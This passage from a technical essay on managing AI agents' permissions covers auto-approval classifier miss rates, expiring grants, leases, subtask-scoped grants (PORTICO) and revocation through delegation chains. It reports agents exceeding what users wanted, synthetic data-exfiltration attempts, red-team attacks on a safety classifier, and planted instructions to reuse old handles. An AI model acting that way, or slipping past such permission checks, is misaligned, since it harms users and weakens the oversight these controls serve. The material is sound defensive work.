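| Dataset | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
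| 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes nearly all of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate matters most for ordinary use because those actions came from real sessions, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

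In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't mention overwriting the shared history, and approval of one action doesn't authorize a similar one later in the session. Overly broad allow rules come from the same mistake of treating approval for one thing as approval for more. When a classifier makes this mistake, though, it lets one action through without leaving a rule in the settings that would permit later ones.

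In later versions, Anthropic added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending code or secrets outside. The classifier also now takes into account whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Across the attacks that Apollo shared and a set that it held back, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These rates aren't comparable to March's 17%, because they come from deliberately hostile test cases and not from an overeager agent's real actions.

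Other changes loosened the rules. Anthropic's classifier used to allow pushes (uploads of code changes) only to the session's own branches, plus routine pushes to the main branch. Since version 2.1.211, it has by default allowed pushes to nearly any branch of the current repository, though it still checks their content. The vendor can change the policy that a classifier's users rely on, so the classifier may later allow an action it once blocked.

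### Where a new prompt doesn't help

A hash can reveal a change in a tool's definition but not in the program behind it. If that program runs on someone else's server, the operator can rewrite it without changing the description. The description can also be inaccurate from the start. MCProspero cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had significant mismatches between the description and the code.

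As a partial answer, Bhatt and colleagues would let the signed definition include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the replies it gives. A change to the contract would then force a new version and a new approval. But a server could also send a copy of every document to somebody else, and the contract would still describe its requests and replies accurately.

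Defenders can fall back on checking what goes to the server. A card like the one Kodathala and colleagues built would show the user which document the agent was about to send, and the user could refuse. This protects documents that should never be sent, but not those the server needs for its legitimate job. Once the server has a document, neither the card nor a classifier on the user's side can detect what happens to it.

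A trusted supplier may also lose control of its own systems. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key published the definition, but after a break-in that could be a thief. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a malicious new version would still need the user's approval, and that the company issuing the tool's credentials could revoke them. The first point is weak if the thief's update looks routine, and in making the second they concede that approvals also need revocation. In the Vercel case the thief used a stolen token, so there was no new definition for anyone to review.

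Strict pinning also causes fatigue. If a user has 50 tools and the publishers reword each description every two months, the user gets 25 prompts a month, nearly all for harmless changes. These numbers are invented but modest. A user who has approved a hundred spelling and grammar corrections is less likely to notice a harmful change.

One option is to ask users for approval less often. Bhatt and colleagues' security analysis describes renewing approval when security-relevant matters change, such as permissions and inputs, although their sample procedure compares the whole definition. The narrower test would prompt users less often, but it would miss the change from "one invoice" to "every invoice", because only the description changed. Showing only the words that differ would make each prompt quicker to read while still catching such changes. A harness could also pass each change to a classifier,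 which isn't subject to fatigue, and ask the user only about the doubtful ones, though the classifier would miss some changes too.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who became more likely to say yes after each prompt. When the system asked about every consequential action, 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 62% when it asked about none. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the attacks that still succeeded used actions the policy no longer asked about. The ranking changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, which the study did not measure. Fewer prompts seem to help only if the designer can tell beforehand which actions are dangerous.

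## The case for grants that expire

Some mistaken grants will get through however carefully people and classifiers check requests, and whoever approved them will think the matter is settled. An expiry rule ends these grants anyway. The user or the product sets the rule at the time of approval, so nobody has to notice the mistake later, remember the grant or know where to find it.

Expiry also removes access that people forget to revoke, whereas a forgotten standing grant stays in force. If the agent still needs a grant that has expired, its next request triggers a prompt and someone can renew it. Otherwise, the access ends without anyone having to act. Owners therefore only have to consider the grants that agents still need, while a periodic review makes them search the whole list for bad ones. Expiry even removes excess permissions that never show up in a log and disables stolen copies of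 a token.

Research on agents has given little attention to permissions that expire. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works in their survey dealt with authority. Those works had ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to make them expire.

### Rules for ending a grant

| The grant ends | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | 30 days after approval | The job may overrun the date, or finish on the first day and leave 29 days of unneeded access |
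| After a number of uses | One purchase | A single use may do all the damage |
| With the session | When the user closes the program | An agent on a server may run in one session for weeks |
| When a subtask closes | When the tests for one change pass | Something has to recognize the end reliably |
| After disuse | Three months without a call | An agent or a thief who keeps using the grant keeps it alive |

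A grant can have several of these rules at once and end when the first one is met. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the software layer on which agents run, that can give any capability an expiry time, a limit on uses, or both. If a person approves a single action, the runtime issues a separate grant that works once. Permission to send sensitive data externally covers one particular payload and one recipient, and it has a deadline.

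A crash can make the count of uses wrong. Suppose an agent may make one payment, and its program crashes just after sending the request. If the runtime hadn't yet counted the payment, the agent could pay again after a restart. Agent libOS therefore reserves the use before it contacts the outside service. If it can establish that the request never started, it gives the use back. Otherwise, it counts the use as spent, so a crash may leave the agent with fewer uses than it was granted, but not more.

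Passing work to other agents can also defeat a use limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item but delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. The remedy is a shared count, in which the first agent to act reserves the only purchase. Agent libOS closes a similar gap by dropping expired and limited-use grants when someone starts a new copy of an agent from a saved state. Zhang recorded no unauthorized effects in the main evaluation, but that evaluation tested the whole runtime, so it doesn't show how much the expiry and use limits contributed.

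Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends an organization-wide registry that records each tool's approved version, the permissions it needs, the date of its security review and an expiration date. Automated workflows remove expired tools and update the agents' settings. If the security team forgets a review, the agents lose the tool, and somebody will notice. Removal may not take effect everywhere at once, because developers' programs typically fetch the registry every 24 hours.

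Android applies the disuse rule to ordinary apps. Since Android 11, released in 2020, the system has reset an app's sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, if the app goes unused for a few months. If someone opens the app again, it has to ask for those permissions again. The rule applies by default to apps built for Android 11 or later, and users can exempt an app.

A rule that revokes grants after disuse fits agents less well than phone apps. An unwanted app mostly sits idle, but a scheduled agent can keep using a grant long after people have stopped reading its output. To detect this, the harness would have to count something a person does, such as opening the agent's reports, and ignore the agent's own calls.

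### Leases

Distributed systems, in which several computers share data over a network, have used expiring rights for decades. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated copy. The workstations hold leases, which give them certain rights for a limited time.

In their example, a workstation loads the typesetting program LaTeX and receives a ten-second lease on it. If the user runs LaTeX again five seconds later, the workstation can use its own copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server again. Anyone who wants to install a new version must wait until each leaseholder has agreed or its lease has run out. If a workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server can't get its agreement, but has to wait only until the lease runs out.

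A lease ends without the server having to contact the leaseholder, which makes leases attractive for permissions too. An administrator may not know which laptop holds an old grant, or may be unable to reach it, but the grant still expires. This depends on accurate clocks because, as Gray and Cheriton point out, a workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. A harness or service that enforces expiry should therefore rely on its own clock, which the agent can't change.

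Shorter leases mean more renewals, and Gray and Cheriton calculated how many. If a workstation reads a file R times per second and the lease lasts t seconds, each renewal covers the read that triggered it plus an average of Rt more. Renewal traffic is therefore 1/(1 + Rt) of what it would be if the workstation checked before every read. In their measurements R was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about 10%. The server's total load was 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended. A lease of a few seconds achieved most of the reduction, and one longer than ten seconds would have added little.

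The same arithmetic applies to approval prompts. If an agent uses a permission 20 times a day, asking every time means 20 prompts a day. A lease of T days reduces this to 20/(1 + 20T) prompts a day, which is slightly under one a day for a one-day lease and one a month for a 30-day lease. The one-day lease already removes 95% of the prompts, so "always allow" adds little convenience for a single permission.

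But users have many permissions. With 30 like this one, one-day leases would produce about 29 prompts a day, and 30-day leases about one a day. A file server can renew a lease in milliseconds, but people get tired of answering prompts. If a person has to make each decision, leases of a few weeks are probably the shortest most users would accept for everyday tools.

Letting software renew the leases would spare the user from doing it but could make expiry pointless. Gray and Cheriton considered having workstations renew leases before they ran out, and noted that an idle workstation would then keep renewing leases on files nobody was using.

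### Short-lived certificates

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person or website, or that the key's holder may do something. Certificates have expiry dates, but a certificate can become wrong before then, for instance when an employee leaves. Issuers traditionally published revocation lists of certificates that people should no longer accept.

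In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Rivest argued that most systems could do without the lists. Whoever accepts a certificate bears the loss if it is out of date, so they should decide how recent it must be. A company might publish its list weekly, but the guard on a sensitive room may want proof from the past day that a visitor still works for the company. Rivest would have the guard demand a certificate issued that day. An employee dismissed the day before can't get one, so the guard doesn't have to check a list.

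Rivest proposed giving certificates two dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the first date. Between the two dates, the issuer expects it to be good, but a careful person might ask for a newer one. Nobody should accept it after the second date. Agent permissions could work the same way. A harness might let an agent read mail on a three-week-old approval but require one from the past hour before the agent moves money.

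Stolen keys needed a separate remedy, so Rivest suggested bureaus that would collect reports of compromised keys and issue recent "certificates of health" for keys with no such report. Here too, the person accepting the certificate asks for recent evidence that the key is good instead of searching a list of bad keys. But the bureau can only withhold the health certificate if someone has reported the theft. Otherwise, the thief can use the key until the ordinary certificate expires, and perhaps obtain a new one.

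McDaniel and Rubin (2001) replied in *A response to “can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?”* that Rivest's objections depended on assumptions about where people use certificates. They compared three settings and found that revocation lists were the most efficient method in some of them.

Websites have since moved towards short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates to websites, now offers some that last 160 hours. Its *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* explains that revocation is unreliable, which leaves many people exposed to a stolen key until the certificate expires. Most of its certificates still last 90 days, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, and industry rules will limit all public website certificates to 47 days from March 2029. The six-day certificates are optional. Help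 Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* quotes the organization as saying that it has no plan to make them the default and that subscribers with fully automated renewal should be able to switch.

Automated renewal is safe enough here because the issuer's software can check the relevant fact, which is whether the applicant controls the website's address. According to *Voting Period Begins* (Wilson, 2025), the proposal that cut certificate lifetimes from 398 days to 47 also cut how long an issuer may rely on an old check of who controls the address, from 398 days to 10. Without the second cut, an issuer could have produced a new certificate every few weeks from a year-old check.

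There is no simple test for whether an agent should still have access to a mailbox. Software can check whether the account exists and whether the agent has used it recently, but not whether the original approval was sensible.

### Why a one-hour token can last for months

OAuth access tokens often last about an hour, but a refresh token renews them without asking the user for consent again. If the refresh token works for six months, one approval can produce about 4,400 consecutive one-hour tokens.

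The short limit on access tokens still helps against some thefts. An application sends its access token with every request, so the token may end up in a log or pass through a compromised server. Someone who copies only that token can use it for an hour at most, but a thief with the refresh token can keep obtaining new access tokens for as long as the refresh token lasts. The limit also doesn't help if the user mistakenly approved a harmful application or gave a good one too much access, because the application holds its refresh token legitimately.

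A mistaken grant's effective lifetime therefore runs from the user's consent until software can no longer renew access without a new check. Spotify limits this period to six months, while Google's disuse rule sets no limit for an agent that runs every night.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would give every capability an end time. An agent that passes a capability to another agent may move the end time earlier but not later, so the second agent's access never outlasts the first's. For long-running work, a controller grants the capability again at intervals and records each renewal. The record would help an investigator, but the renewals limit a mistaken approval only if the controller checks something each time. If it renews on a timer alone, the mistaken approval can stay in force, as it can with a refresh token.

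### Closing a grant with its subtask

A fixed expiry date is only a guess at how long an agent will need a permission. PORTICO, the program that Santos-Grueiro built to study lingering authority, instead ends a permission when the work that required it is finished. PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools. Before the work starts, someone writes a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may ask for later, which events end those later grants, and what it may never do.

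The main example is a small programming job in which the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry the change through to `src/serialization.py`.

1. At the start, the agent can read and edit the API file and its test file, and run the tests for that file. It can't yet open the serialization file.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`, which has nothing to do with the job. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
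3. The agent asks for access to the serialization file. PORTICO finds a rule in the contract that allows the request at this stage and creates a grant. The request itself doesn't open the file.
4. On its next turn, the agent sees new handles, which are references such as `g0001:r1`. The first part is the number of the grant and the second identifies a resource, here the serialization file. PORTICO keeps a record of the task, file and operations for which each handle is valid, and whether the grant is still open.
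5. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
6. The tests pass. The contract names this as a closing event, so PORTICO ends the grant and removes its handles from the list the agent sees. The agent still has its original access to the API file.
7. The agent tries the old handle again. PORTICO finds that the grant has closed and refuses before anything happens to the file.

The model may well retain the file's name and handle, but neither works without an open grant. To regain access, the agent needs a new grant, which PORTICO issues only after a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of another stage of the work. Santos-Grueiro calls the closing step revocation, but the contract fixes the closing events in advance, so the grant ends by expiry.

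The earlier comparison tested PORTICO, a permission program, against an otherwise identical version that never closed a grant. In the first test below, the agent tried to reread a file after closure. The second test used prepared scripts. In the third, a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, encountered planted instructions to reuse an old handle.

| Attempt after the subtask had closed | Went through with PORTICO | Went through without closure |
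|---|---|---|
| Reading a file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing to a file through an old handle, which the contract forbade | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Live model changing files, altering git data or contacting a network address | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

In the reread tests, both versions completed all ten tasks. In the live tests, both also allowed all six legitimate uses before closure.

These clean splits follow almost directly from the design, since one program closes grants and the other doesn't. They show that closure works as intended and can have no drawbacks on a suitable task. But the tasks were small and controlled. On 14 further tasks in real open-source projects, the agent did nothing forbidden under any of the six systems tested, even when it had full access throughout.

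Santos-Grueiro also tested a version that kept showing the model a broad menu of actions after closure but applied the same checks before running any of them. It too blocked all six of the live model's late actions, so the protection came from the check at the moment of use. Hiding closed grants from the model had a less certain benefit. It reduced refused requests from 84 to 67 in one set of tasks, but in another set PORTICO refused 48 requests, compared with 39 for the version with the broad menu.

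PORTICO's guarantee holds only if every action passes through it and the contract is right. An agent with another route to the files or the network could ignore the handles. When Santos-Grueiro altered the contract to let the agent request the packaging notes, PORTICO granted the request. Writing a contract is therefore a kind of approval, and that approval can be too broad. The study didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

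If those conditions hold, ending a grant with its subtask protects against much faster misuse than a monthly expiry does. Suppose misuse takes a day on average to occur, noticing still takes 180 days on average, and the subtask takes ten minutes. Under the earlier formula, the chance of misuse is 99% with a 30-day expiry and under 1% with a ten-minute one. This assumes that misuse comes at a random time. A malicious tool that does its damage on the first call can do so before even a ten-minute grant expires.

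### Interrupted jobs and the end of a subtask

Any expiry rule can cut off legitimate work. If an agent is moving a database to a new server and its access expires three hours into a four-hour job, the data may end up split between the old server and the new one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how a token may outlive its task, or expire partway through and force the agent to ask again without any record of why it needed access. The person who gets that second request will be tempted to approve whatever lets the job finish.

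Closing grants by subtask avoids arbitrary dates but can also interrupt work. In a supplementary set of 42 runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31, while a version without closure completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or gave the agent no way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't request a new one. PORTICO did nothing forbidden in any of these runs, but many users will switch off a tool that leaves a quarter of jobs unfinished, and they will then lose its protection.

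Narrow starting permissions work only if the agent can ask for more. On 37 other tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 21% of runs when the agent had only its initial permissions and 87% when it could request grants. With a fixed list of allowed tools and no closure, the agent completed 97%.

Designers can reduce the interruptions without going back to standing grants. Before starting a job, a harness could compare its expected length with the time left on the grant and, if the grant is too short, ask for an extension while the user is still at the keyboard. For work that can't safely stop halfway, it could let the current operation finish and refuse the next one. Both methods require an estimate of how long the work will take, and agents' jobs vary a lot in length.

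The system also needs a way to decide when a subtask is over. PORTICO gives the model's statements no weight, because an attacker who influences the model could make it report that the subtask is unfinished. PORTICO accepts only the result of a test it ran itself, a signal from the workflow software, or an instruction from a signed-in user. If the model reports that a subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the claim and leaves the grant unchanged.

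Programming suits this approach because passing tests give a clear signal that the work is finished. When an agent is researching suppliers or planning a trip, there may be no test to pass, and the person who could say the work is finished may have stopped paying attention. Tests can also fail indefinitely, leaving the grant open until another event closes it. A time limit would be a sensible backstop in both cases, since it takes effect even if nobody notices that the work has ended.

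### Renewal by habit

If a user clicks "renew" whenever the button appears, a 30-day grant works much like a permanent one. Very short periods can make this worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking too often tires people and leads them to choose broad "remember my approval" options, which would replace many narrow, expiring grants with one standing grant. Much of the case for expiry depends on how carefully people review renewals, which is an empirical question.

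Expiry has some value even when people renew grants carelessly, because a renewal prompt appears only if someone or something still tries to use the grant. Permissions left over from finished projects, abandoned tools and departed colleagues' experiments lapse without anyone having to make a good decision. The mistaken grants most likely to survive are those in regular use, such as a broad rule that an agent relies on every day.

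Systems can make renewals rarer by saving short time limits for dangerous permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, would let agents that meet certain trust requirements keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, agents would get access only when they need it and only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Users would see fewer prompts, and those prompts would be more likely to deserve attention.

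This works only if permissions are sorted correctly by risk, and a routine permission can still be dangerous. Coding agents run Python all the time, so a careless designer might classify `python *` as low-risk and never set it to expire.

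## The case for fast and complete revocation

An expiry date set in advance doesn't change when new information arrives. If a tool's supplier has a break-in a week after the approval, a 30-day grant still has 23 days to run. Pinning doesn't help when a thief copies a token, an employee leaves or a company drops a supplier, so somebody has to withdraw the grant.

People who put revocation first accept standing grants because useful agents need them. An agent that sorts a support mailbox every night needs access while the person who approved it is asleep. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls for expiry times long enough for an agent to act regularly and short enough to limit the risk. Any such expiry time is a guess, but if the owner can revoke the grant at any moment, it can last as long as the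 job does.

Fast revocation matters most right after someone discovers a problem. Suppose thieves take ten days on average to use a stolen token, and a company learns that one was stolen at a random point in its 30-day grant. The chance that the thief uses the token in time is about 68% if the company waits for the grant to expire, and about 0.4% if it revokes the token within an hour. The ten-day figure is invented, and the comparison assumes that the company learns of the theft, which often doesn't happen.

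A complete revocation also has to reach every copy of the credential and, often, any access the holder passed on to others. Computer scientists worked on both problems in the 1970s.

### Recalling a copied capability

A capability in the strict sense, an unforgeable token for using a resource, is easy to share and hard to take back. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, considered a program A that gives program B a capability for an object X. B can copy it and pass the copies to other programs. If A later trusts B less, A can give B a weaker capability, but B still has the old one.

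Redell considered several ways to get the capability back, all with serious drawbacks. The operating system could stop everything else and search every program's memory for copies. A could take control of B and search only B's memory, but B would then have to trust A completely, and copies might already be elsewhere. The owner of X could change X's internal identifier, but that would disable every capability for X, including those of programs that should keep their access. The system could forbid copying, but then programs couldn't even pass capabilities to the procedures they call.

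The better approach was to never give B a capability for X in the first place:

1. A creates a small record, called a link, and stores in it a capability for X with only the privileges that B should have.
2. A gives B a capability that points to the link.
3. When B uses this capability, the system follows the link and carries out the operation on X. B never receives the capability inside the link, so B can't copy it.
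4. To revoke access, A destroys the link. B's capability and all its copies then lead nowhere. A can also leave the link in place and remove some of its privileges.

To lend its access to a third program, B adds a link of its own. The third program's requests then pass through both links, and the system allows only what both permit. B can cut off the third program without affecting any other program, and A can cut off both.

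The system would need many tiny records and would have to follow a chain of links on every access, and Redell worried that this overhead could be prohibitive for ordinary memory reads. A badly made chain could also loop back on itself and never reach X. For these reasons, the thesis proposes building revocation into the operating system. The overhead matters much less for AI agents, because a tool call usually involves a network request or a new process and takes far longer than looking up a record.

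Bucci and colleagues include a proposal by Alan Karp, their report's editor, to give agents an intermediary of this kind. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, would hold the passwords and tokens, and the agent would have to ask it to use them. PORTICO's handles work in a similar way. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing everything it has would get only a reference to the intermediary, which the owner can switch off.

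The switch is useful only if the agent has its own credential. Bucci and colleagues compare sharing a credential to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You can't shut the friend out without changing the code for yourself, and the club can't tell which of you came in. A developer who pastes a personal access key into an agent's settings has the same problem. Revoking the key stops the agent but also breaks everything else that uses it, so the developer has a reason to delay.

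### Access lists and capabilities

Access lists offer a simpler way to revoke. The resource, or a central service acting for it, stores a list of who may use the resource and checks the list at each request. To end someone's access, the owner removes their name, and there are no copies of the permission to track down. An agent's allow rules work much like this, so deleting a rule ends the permission it gave.

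This contrast led many researchers to conclude that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller, Yee and Shapiro call that conclusion the Irrevocability Myth in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They agree that nobody can take a capability away from its holder, but a person can still end the access it gives by using a pair of small forwarding objects. In their example, Alice gives Bob the first object, which passes his messages to the second, which passes them to the resource. Alice keeps control of the second and can make it stop forwarding messages. Bob still has his capability after that, but it no longer works, and neither do any copies he gave to others. Miller and colleagues credit the method to Redell.

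They also concede that the conclusion is correct for capabilities that work like keys, which anyone can copy and which open a lock directly, because there is nowhere to put a forwarder. OAuth tokens resemble such keys. To revoke one, the provider has to keep a record of which tokens are still valid and make sure that services check it, so revocable tokens usually depend on something like an access list at the provider.

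In a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper answers each objection by adding an extension to the capability model. Gutmann (2015) objects that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can demolish all sorts of "myths".

History gives the critics some support. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, a chapter in a book on capability machines, reports that only one of the systems the book examined, IBM's System/38, had attempted revocation. System/38 looked up some permissions in a user's profile, an approach that mixes capabilities and access lists. But Miller and colleagues cite CAP-III, which implemented Redell's method, and KeyKOS and EROS, which made it faster by storing where the links led. Revocable capabilities are clearly feasible, but designers have to plan for them, and many didn't.

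Access lists have a different weakness. They keep a poor record of why someone has access. Bucci and colleagues describe a case in which Alice shares a file with Bob, and Bob asks her to add Carol. The log shows only that Alice added Carol. If Bob later asks Alice to remove Carol, Alice must rely on memory to judge whether he is entitled to withdraw that access. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, so adding and deleting a list entry for each one is impractical. A server is therefore likely to rely on the identity of the user who started them, and the owner then can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of that user's agents.

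### Who keeps access after a revocation

An agent may receive the same permission from two sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that delegation in multi-agent systems can branch and merge, so the record of who passed access to whom is a graph rather than a chain.

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out a revocation rule for System R, an IBM database in which any user could create a table, grant others access to it, and let them grant that access further. Revoking a grant should leave everything as if that grant had never been made. Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, describe the mechanism as essentially unchanged in later database systems.

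Suppose A is a person who controls a project's files. A gives read access to a planning agent, B, and a documentation agent, D, and both pass it to a search agent, C. The search agent passes it to a translation agent, E. The system records when each grant was made:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10 | A to B |
| 20 | A to D |
| 30 | B to C |
| 35 | C to E |
| 40 | D to C |

At time 50, A revokes B's access. The system then works outwards from B:

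1. B has no other source of access, so the system also revokes B's grant to C.
2. C still has the grant from D, which goes back to A. C can continue to read the files.
3. C gave E access at time 35, five units before D's grant arrived. Without A's grant to B, C would have had nothing to pass on at that time, so the system revokes E's access too.

C keeps only the permissions D gave it. If B had passed on permission to read and edit, but D had passed on only permission to read, C could no longer edit.

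It may look odd that E loses access, since C is allowed to read the files and could grant E access again a moment later. A system that ignored when the grants were made and looked only for an unbroken path from A would find one through D and C, and E would keep its access. For agents, this would mean fewer interruptions. But if A's grant to B was a mistake, C's grant to E depended on that mistake, and it seems reasonable to require someone to review it.

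The times also let the system handle circular grants. Suppose D isn't involved, B grants C access at time 30, and C grants it back to B at time 35. When A revokes B's access, a system that ignored the times would leave both grants in place, because B still has a grant from C and C still has one from B. Griffiths and Wade's system compares the times. B's remaining grant dates from 35, so B couldn't have used it to grant C access at 30. The system therefore revokes B's grant to C and then, because C has no access left, revokes C's grant to B.

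Two years later, Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that the system could take away access that a user should keep, because it stored only one grant of each type between any two users. Suppose B gets access from A at time 10 and grants it to C at time 20. B then gets access from D at time 30 and grants it to C again at time 40. The system would discard this last grant as a duplicate. If A then revoked B's access, B's remaining access would date from time 30. The stored grant to C, from time 20, would predate it, so C would lose access even though the grant at time 40 was valid. Fagin corrected this by keeping both grants. A registry for agents should likewise record repeated approvals separately, even if they look redundant.

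### How far to revoke

People revoke access for different reasons, and the same rule doesn't suit them all. If an employee moves to another department, colleagues may still need the access that the employee gave them. If the employee abused that access, it makes sense to withdraw everything they handed out. A classification that Hagström and colleagues published in 2001 separates three choices:

| Choice | When the holder no longer needs access | When someone may have compromised the holder |
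|---|---|---|
| What happens to access that the holder passed on? | Keep it and assign a new owner | End it |
| What happens to the holder's access from other sources? | Keep it | End it |
| Can someone grant the access again? | Yes | Not until someone lifts a ban |

*The left-hand column gives the choices. The two recommendations are suggestions for agents and not part of the classification.*

Griffiths and Wade's rule ends the access that the holder passed on but leaves access from other sources in place. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a second kind of revocation that also leaves in place the access the holder granted to others. This would suit a company that replaces its planning agent with a newer one and wants the search agent to keep working.

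In the earlier example, C kept its access through D. That is the right result if A is only replacing B. But if an attacker has taken over B, and B has been sending instructions to C, the attacker may be influencing C too, and leaving C with access is dangerous. Under Griffiths and Wade's basic rule, only the person or program that made a grant may revoke it, so A can't remove D's grant to C. A would have to revoke D's access too, or have some stronger power to cut off C directly.

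Griffiths and Wade proposed labels as a partial solution. If A labels a grant "migration", revoking it also ends any grant that the recipient passed on under the same label, even if the recipient has the same privilege from another source. They point out that without labels, A can't predict whether anyone the recipient granted access to will keep it, because A can't see the recipient's other sources. With labels, a company could close a project and be fairly sure that all access passed on for the project had ended.

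How far revocation should reach is still an open question. In a discussion of Karp's *Access control use cases* (2025), Jonathan Shapiro argued that people rarely want to revoke access all the way down the chain of delegation. When a company fires someone, it usually wants to cut off that person's access, whatever its source. Karp replied that the danger is sock puppets, false identities to which someone can pass their access before losing it. This concern seems more pressing for agents than for people, since a compromised agent that can start other agents could create a dozen helpers in a minute. Cascading revocation is therefore the safer default after a suspected compromise, though it will sometimes stop useful work.

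### A registry that supports revocation

To revoke a grant, someone has to find it and know what depends on it. The fields in Sharma and Shah's registry, which include time windows and whether a person must approve each use, describe what the agent may do. For revocation, the registry also needs to record where each grant came from and where it has been passed on.

The sample entry below combines fields from several of the proposals and products already discussed. The company and the people are invented.

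| Field | Sample entry | Use when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grant number and holder | 204, the support agent | Lets other records refer to this grant |
| Approver | R. Okafor, March 3, 2026 | Identifies someone who may know why the grant exists |
| What the approver saw | "Read the support mailbox and save draft replies" | Helps an investigator judge whether the mistake was visible |
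| Content hash | 9f2c41… (mail tool, version 2.3) | Finds every grant for a compromised version |
| Scope | Read messages and save drafts in one mailbox; no sending | Limits what the investigator has to check |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Leaves someone responsible after the approver has left |
| Last use | December 2, 2026 | Suggests whether revocation will interrupt anything |
| Expiry | March 3, 2027 | Ends the grant if nobody revokes it |
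| Derived grants | 211 (translation agent, read only); refresh token at the mail provider | Shows what else to withdraw |
| State | Active | Tells the harness whether to allow a call |

If the mail tool's publisher announces that version 2.3 contains malicious code, the security team can search for the hash, find grant 204 and any others like it, and follow the derived grants to the translation agent and the mail provider. Without a registry, the team might not realize that the translation agent was involved.

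The list of derived grants will be incomplete if holders don't report the access they pass on. Companies often try to prevent holders from passing access on, but Bucci and colleagues consider such bans counterproductive because people and agents find ways round them. Karp recalls that Hewlett-Packard's handbook made it a firing offence to share a login password with anyone outside the IT department, yet virtually all managers gave theirs to their assistants to get work done. When one agent lends another its credential, nobody can cut off the second agent without also cutting off the first, and the log attributes the second agent's actions to the first. A registry that makes delegation quick and easy is likely to have more accurate records than one that forbids it.

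### Suspending and retiring a grant

A grant in the registry can be in one of four states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Registered | The registry has a record of the grant, but the agent can't use it yet |
| Active | The harness allows calls within the grant's scope |
| Suspended | The harness refuses every call, but the owner can restore the grant |
| Retired | The grant has ended permanently; the registry keeps the record and the system destroys any credentials |

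Suspension is useful because people often have to act before they know what has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that acting on a real alarm would prevent $50,000 of damage. If suspending a grant over a false alarm and later restoring it costs $100 in delayed work, suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.2%. If the owner deletes the grant and has to spend $2,000 setting everything up again, the chance has to exceed about 3.8%. People can therefore act on much weaker evidence when the action is cheap and reversible. For the same reason, a company could let any employee suspend a grant but require the owner's agreement to reactivate it.

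Deletion can also destroy information that the company needs. Once the entry for grant 204 is gone, nobody can use it to find the translation agent's access or check what Okafor saw before approving it. An agent that finds its permission missing may ask for it again, and a user who doesn't know about the investigation may say yes. If the entry is instead marked as suspended, the harness can refuse the request and explain why.

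A registry should not give a retired grant's number to a new grant. Redell noted that after A erases the capability stored in a place, B may still have a pointer to that place and can use any capability A later puts there. Reusing a number such as 204 would create the same risk with any agent or log that still referred to the old grant.

Expiry dates are useful even in a design that relies mainly on revocation, because records of revoked grants accumulate and some systems have to check them at every request. For example, if an agent carries a signed certificate that proves its access, the service must check whether anyone has revoked it. Bucci and colleagues recommend giving every delegation an expiry date so that the service can eventually delete the records of revoked ones.

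### Revocation in existing services

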